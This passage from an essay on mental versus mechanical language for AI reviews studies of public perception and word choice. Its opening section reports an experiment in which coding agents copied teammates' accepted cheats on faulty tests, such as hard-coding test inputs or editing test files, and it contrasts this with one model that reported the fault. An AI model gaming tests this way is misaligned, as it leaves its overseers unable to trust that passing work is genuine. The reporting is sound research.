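The functional description contains two explanations that researchers can test separately: a cheat gives agents a method, and its acceptance gives them permission. Labeling the cheat as rejected would make no difference if agents needed only the method, and would leave the cheat with no effect if they needed only permission. Vaid kept the code the same and added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents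 who then saw them still cheated. These results give engineers a reason to consider removing rejected cheats from the shared file, as well as marking them.

There is less evidence about what happens inside the agents. Vaid trained a probe on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, and even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. "Permission" is a good name for a pattern in the agents' behavior, but nobody has yet found a corresponding state inside gpt-5.6-luna.

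The mental description had some value because it helped produce the experiment. Psychologists have found that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them and meet with approval. Vaid reasoned that agents might respond to acceptance in the same way, recorded that prediction in advance, and was right. By Dennett's standard, treating the agents as somewhat like people was worthwhile.

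It would also have misled readers. Most agents copied cheats that the file marked as rejected, whereas a person who saw a colleague caught cheating might think twice. Encouragement from the cheater, which might sway a person, made almost no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without. In networks of 256 agents where cheating on the first problem reached 30%, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second, so they hadn't become cheats in the sense that people do.

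Words for character cause the same trouble when the results are flattering. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Calling the model honest would suggest that it behaves this way in general, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. "Reported the fault in all 84 cases" gives Claude full credit without implying that it will do the same elsewhere. The warning from Lasser-Chere and colleagues against treating a good record as good character looks sound here.

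Even "cheated" needs a definition. Vaid used it for code that named particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. Vaid counted a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest. Defined this way, the word describes code judged against a rule and doesn't imply guilt. Replacing it with "noncompliant output selection" would make the study harder to read without making it more accurate.

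A fair one-sentence summary would use both mechanical and mental wording: agents broke an explicit rule far more often when their input showed that a teammate's violation had been accepted. This leaves out temptation, for which there is no evidence, without reducing the result to a change in probabilities.

### What developers write

Anthropic uses mental words freely and often adds that it is uncertain, but the uncertainty doesn't always concern the doubtful part of the claim. For example, a reader could object that evidence from rhyming couplets didn't justify saying that Claude "will plan" many words ahead. Anthropic's acknowledgment that nobody knows whether Claude feels anything doesn't answer that objection, because whether a model plans is a separate question from whether it feels.

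LaCroix and colleagues also criticize the word "introspection". They quote an Anthropic researcher's statement that a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state. By itself, that is a low bar, since a phone can display its battery level. The experiments with planted concepts required more than that, and the same paper called the ability unreliable. This is close to what McDermott wanted, except that the paper puts the impressive name in its title and the qualification further down.

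"Thinking" is more of a problem because it has become a product label. Developers use it for text that a model writes before its final answer, and the open model Qwen 3 has a setting that switches "thinking" on. LaCroix and colleagues trace part of this usage to an influential paper on "chain of thought" prompting. That paper left open whether the network was really reasoning, but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". The label can lead readers to take the written text for a full record of how the model reached its answer, although such text can omit the real causes. It can also lead them to think that a model does no intermediate work unless it writes something down, although Claude represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin without writing it down. "Written working" would be a better name for this text.

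Google describes AI agents as software that can "pursue goals" and show "reasoning, planning, and memory". LaCroix and colleagues reply that an agent is just a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores results and repeats until some condition is met. They think the name is most of what is new. Both descriptions can be true of the same program. An engineer can use the description of the loop to build an agent, but not to predict what the finished agent will do when a test is faulty. Knowing what the developers rewarded the agent for achieving helps with that prediction.

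Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on consumer AI, objects to treating models as beings that might have experiences. His objection applies to words that imply experience, such as "suffers". It doesn't apply to "plans" or "knows" when a writer defines them by what a model's internal states do, because those definitions don't involve experience. Mechanical wording can't show that Suleyman is right, either. "The model outputs tokens" would be true whether or not the model felt anything, so someone who denies that models have experiences needs an argument about experience.

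### Who benefits

Companies have an obvious reason to prefer mental wording, since it helps them sell products. The practice predates their products, as John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract money for a summer workshop. According to LaCroix and colleagues, such words now make a paper seem novel, set a product apart, give journalists a story and suggest growth to investors. Their evidence is mainly examples, so it shows that the incentives exist but not how much any company has gained from a particular word.

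Mental wording can also shift blame. Lin recounts that after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, a tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible separately from the airline, and held the airline liable. Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry that phrases such as "the agent decided" make this kind of excuse easier, because they name the agent where they should name a responsible person.

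Companies can also benefit from mechanical wording, though researchers have given this much less attention. Glosslighting depends on a mechanical description to fall back on. A company can advertise a system that reasons, then tell a critic that "reasoning" only means text generated before the answer. A company that doesn't want to discuss how it treats its models could also find it convenient to call them statistics, but that is a guess about motives, not a documented case.

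Someone's motive for describing a system a certain way is a reason to check the description, but it can't show that the description is false. IBM's claim that Watson "understands context and nuance" would have needed the same evidence if a charity had made it.

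## What do the two kinds of wording lead readers to believe?

People who object to human-like words for AI often say these words make readers trust the systems too much. Researchers can test this by giving people human-like and mechanical descriptions of the same system and comparing their opinions.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the two kinds of wording with 954 people and 16 invented products. Emily Bender co-wrote the paper, which says there are many good arguments against describing such systems in human terms. Participants saw the products in pairs, such as two personal assistants, with one described in human terms and the other in mechanical terms. When asked which they would trust more for their own use, they chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a gap that chance could easily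 produce.

Wording did seem to matter for some products. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the study, and mechanical descriptions of drones in one round. But with so many comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance. The two products in a pair also did different jobs, which may have mattered more than the wording. One participant explained a choice by saying they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

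Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about much more than trust. Their 815 participants, all living in the United States, mostly read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

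Before and after reading, participants said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They also ranked different parties by how responsible they were for various harms. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system.

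The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues' Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favored no effect or a small one. Altogether, 366 people read human-like versions and 352 read mechanical ones. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a large effect would probably have been detected.

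A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinions did shift, and they described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterwards. So one reading session can change people's opinions, but an article's claims seem to matter far more than whether it uses words like "think" or "mechanisms". Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to human-like wording could still have an effect that doesn't appear after one session.

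The result on responsibility is also relevant to the worry that phrases such as "the agent decided" help companies shift blame. The wording didn't easily sway ordinary readers in this experiment, although its effect might be different in a contract or a court case.

### "They simply predict what word comes next"

The mechanical texts in those two studies avoided human-like words, but the comparison wasn't designed to test the dismissive phrase. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They recruited 470 people with little knowledge of AI, who watched one of three short videos or none. The "machine" video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The "tool" video gave advice on using them, and the "companion" video compared talking to one with talking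 to a close friend. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video had no detectable effect. Ratings for emotional capacities could hardly have fallen, since they averaged only 1.62 without the companion video. But ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, averaged 4.47 and could have fallen a lot. Hearing that models predict words apparently didn't convince people that models can't reason.

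People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models overall than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The companion video made people see more of a mind in language models without making them more trusting, although arguments about human-like wording often treat belief in a machine's mind and trust in its answers as the same problem. The companion video's viewers rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 after the tool video.

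Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people and gave them eight hard factual questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that you can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen.

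The machine video made people slightly warier of self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% among all participants. This wariness may have little practical benefit, because half of those answers were correct, and rejecting more of them indiscriminately wouldn't make anyone more accurate.

This test did not isolate the effect of the phrase, which took up one sentence of a nearly five-minute video. The video also explained how models use context, compared this with how the viewer would finish a sentence, and ended by saying that language models are transforming society. A magazine essay that uses the phrase to dismiss AI gives readers a very different message.

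No published experiment seems to have tested what people infer from "it just predicts the next word" about a system's abilities or risks. Researchers could easily run one by showing the phrase to half of a group, asking everyone which of 50 tasks a current model can complete, and then giving the model the tasks. The results would show whether the phrase makes people underestimate the model or corrects an overestimate.

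### The metaphors people choose

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and collected about 12,000 answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The samples closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain (about 10% each), followed by a search engine (9%). Only 0.5% compared AI to a thief.

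Cheng and colleagues used language models to score the answers. They judged whether an answer made AI sound human by using a model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counted as human-like. The share of human-like answers rose by 34% over the period, a score for warmth rose by 41%, and a score for competence fell by 8%.

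Some scores for individual answers are odd. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both counted as warm. So did one participant's description of AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding, though it scored low on competence. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

The metaphors people used for AI were correlated with their attitudes toward it. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The figures for willingness to adopt AI were similar.

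Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes, so the metaphors may not have produced the trust. Someone who has had good results from a chatbot may trust it and call it an assistant for the same reason. More human-like metaphors also didn't always accompany more trust. Men trusted AI more than women did, but their metaphors were less human-like.

The trend of the public seeing more of a mind in these systems may not have lasted. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, average ratings of five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, though they asked a different question of different people.

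### Research papers and the news

Lin summarizes several studies of what people write about AI. Computer science papers have increasingly described AI in human-like terms, and news reports about the research amplify this. After the release of ChatGPT, news coverage also focused more on danger and described AI as more human-like.

These studies measure wording, and readers' beliefs may not change with it. Warnings and human-like wording also became more common together, so it would be hard to tell which had caused any change in readers' beliefs. Hou and colleagues varied the two separately, and only the warnings had a substantial effect.

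Lin also cites Inie and colleagues' study as evidence that human-like features of an interface change how people judge accuracy and risk. But that study tested product descriptions, not interfaces, and found no overall effect on trust. The belief that human-like wording misleads the public seems common enough that even a careful review can overstate a study's support for it.

### "Highbrow misinformation"

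Kelsey Piper makes the opposite complaint in her column for The Argument, that mechanical wording misleads people. Joseph Heath first used the term "highbrow misinformation" for writing about climate change in respected publications with well-informed readers, where the accurate version is often somewhere in the text but the framing leads most readers to misunderstand it. Piper thinks "it just predicts the next word" works the same way. The phrase sounds technical, contains some truth and lets readers dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings about AI. She says readers of Tyler Austin Harper's essay in The Atlantic will finish it "more misled than when they started".

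That is a claim about readers, but Piper offers no data on them. The phrase does leave out post-training, but what readers already believed affects how many of them this misleads, and about what. Someone who uses a coding agent every day may read the essay and disagree.

Piper also suspects that the phrase is popular because it is reassuring. Chen and colleagues' result is mildly consistent with this, since people who saw the machine video felt better about language models than people who saw no video. But the question they answered was about overall feelings and didn't mention danger.

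Her own advice could mislead people too. She writes that for almost any computer task, the best way to predict Claude's behavior is to imagine a very smart, very motivated person. One reader asked whether she would give Claude Code a credit card and let it book her flights. Another complained that people now treat the failure of the "stochastic parrot" argument as proof that superintelligence is five to ten years away.

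### Minds behind fluent text

Bender worries mainly about the text that models produce, and less about the words people use to describe models. The interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) covers how this worry began. When she and her co-authors wrote about stochastic parrots in late 2020, language models mostly worked inside other systems. In automatic transcription, for example, a model helped choose between possible wordings of what a person had said. Once models began producing their own text, she feared that readers would assume a person was behind it and accountable for it.

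The experiments are more relevant to Bender's worry than to Piper's charge, though they don't test either directly. The results for the companion video show that a few minutes of persuasion can make people see more of a mind in language models. But participants watched a video about models rather than reading text written by one, and most attributed almost no feelings to models, whichever description they were given.

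Theta's answers are closer to what Bender has in mind, since people read them and decided whether to rely on them. These readers agreed with 62% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. They also agreed more often when Theta was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), perhaps because the questions invited common misconceptions. These results are a reason to worry about reliance on fluent text.

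However, reading the text didn't make people think there was more of a mind behind it. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already worked with Theta's answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower (5.41) than people who hadn't (5.83). Theta was unusually unreliable, so a more reliable assistant might have had the opposite effect.

The machine video didn't lower people's ratings of models' mental capacities. This is some evidence against a strong version of Piper's charge, that hearing about word prediction is enough to make people dismiss a model's reasoning. But Piper is mostly concerned that readers will underestimate what AI can do and how it may change their lives, and these experiments didn't measure that.

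### Seeing people as language models

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender objects that this belittles people to make the technology look better. Robert Farrow, one of her interviewers, recalls a philosophy professor who joked that he too thinks one word after another.

In May 2026 the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro named this way of thinking "LLMorphism", which he defines as the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model (Capraro 2026, *LLMorphism*). He suggests that people used to infer a mind from fluent speech, and that some may now reason in the other direction, that if a language model can talk like a person, perhaps a person thinks like a language model. They would then have terms such as "training data" and "next-token prediction" ready for describing themselves.

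Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He objects to treating these similarities to language models as a full account of human thought, which would leave out bodies, feelings and responsibility to other people. He imagines employers who see staff as producers of text and so easy to replace, and doctors who listen to what patients say but overlook how ill they look.

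All of this is still a hypothesis. Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may turn out to be negligible. Researchers could begin testing it by showing people Chen and colleagues' machine video and then asking how they think their own minds work. The video invites viewers to notice how they would complete "My favorite summer activity is going to the ..." and tells them that a model's attention works similarly. Capraro expects nurses, therapists and teachers of young children to be harder to persuade than most, because their work constantly involves sides of people that have little to do with producing text.
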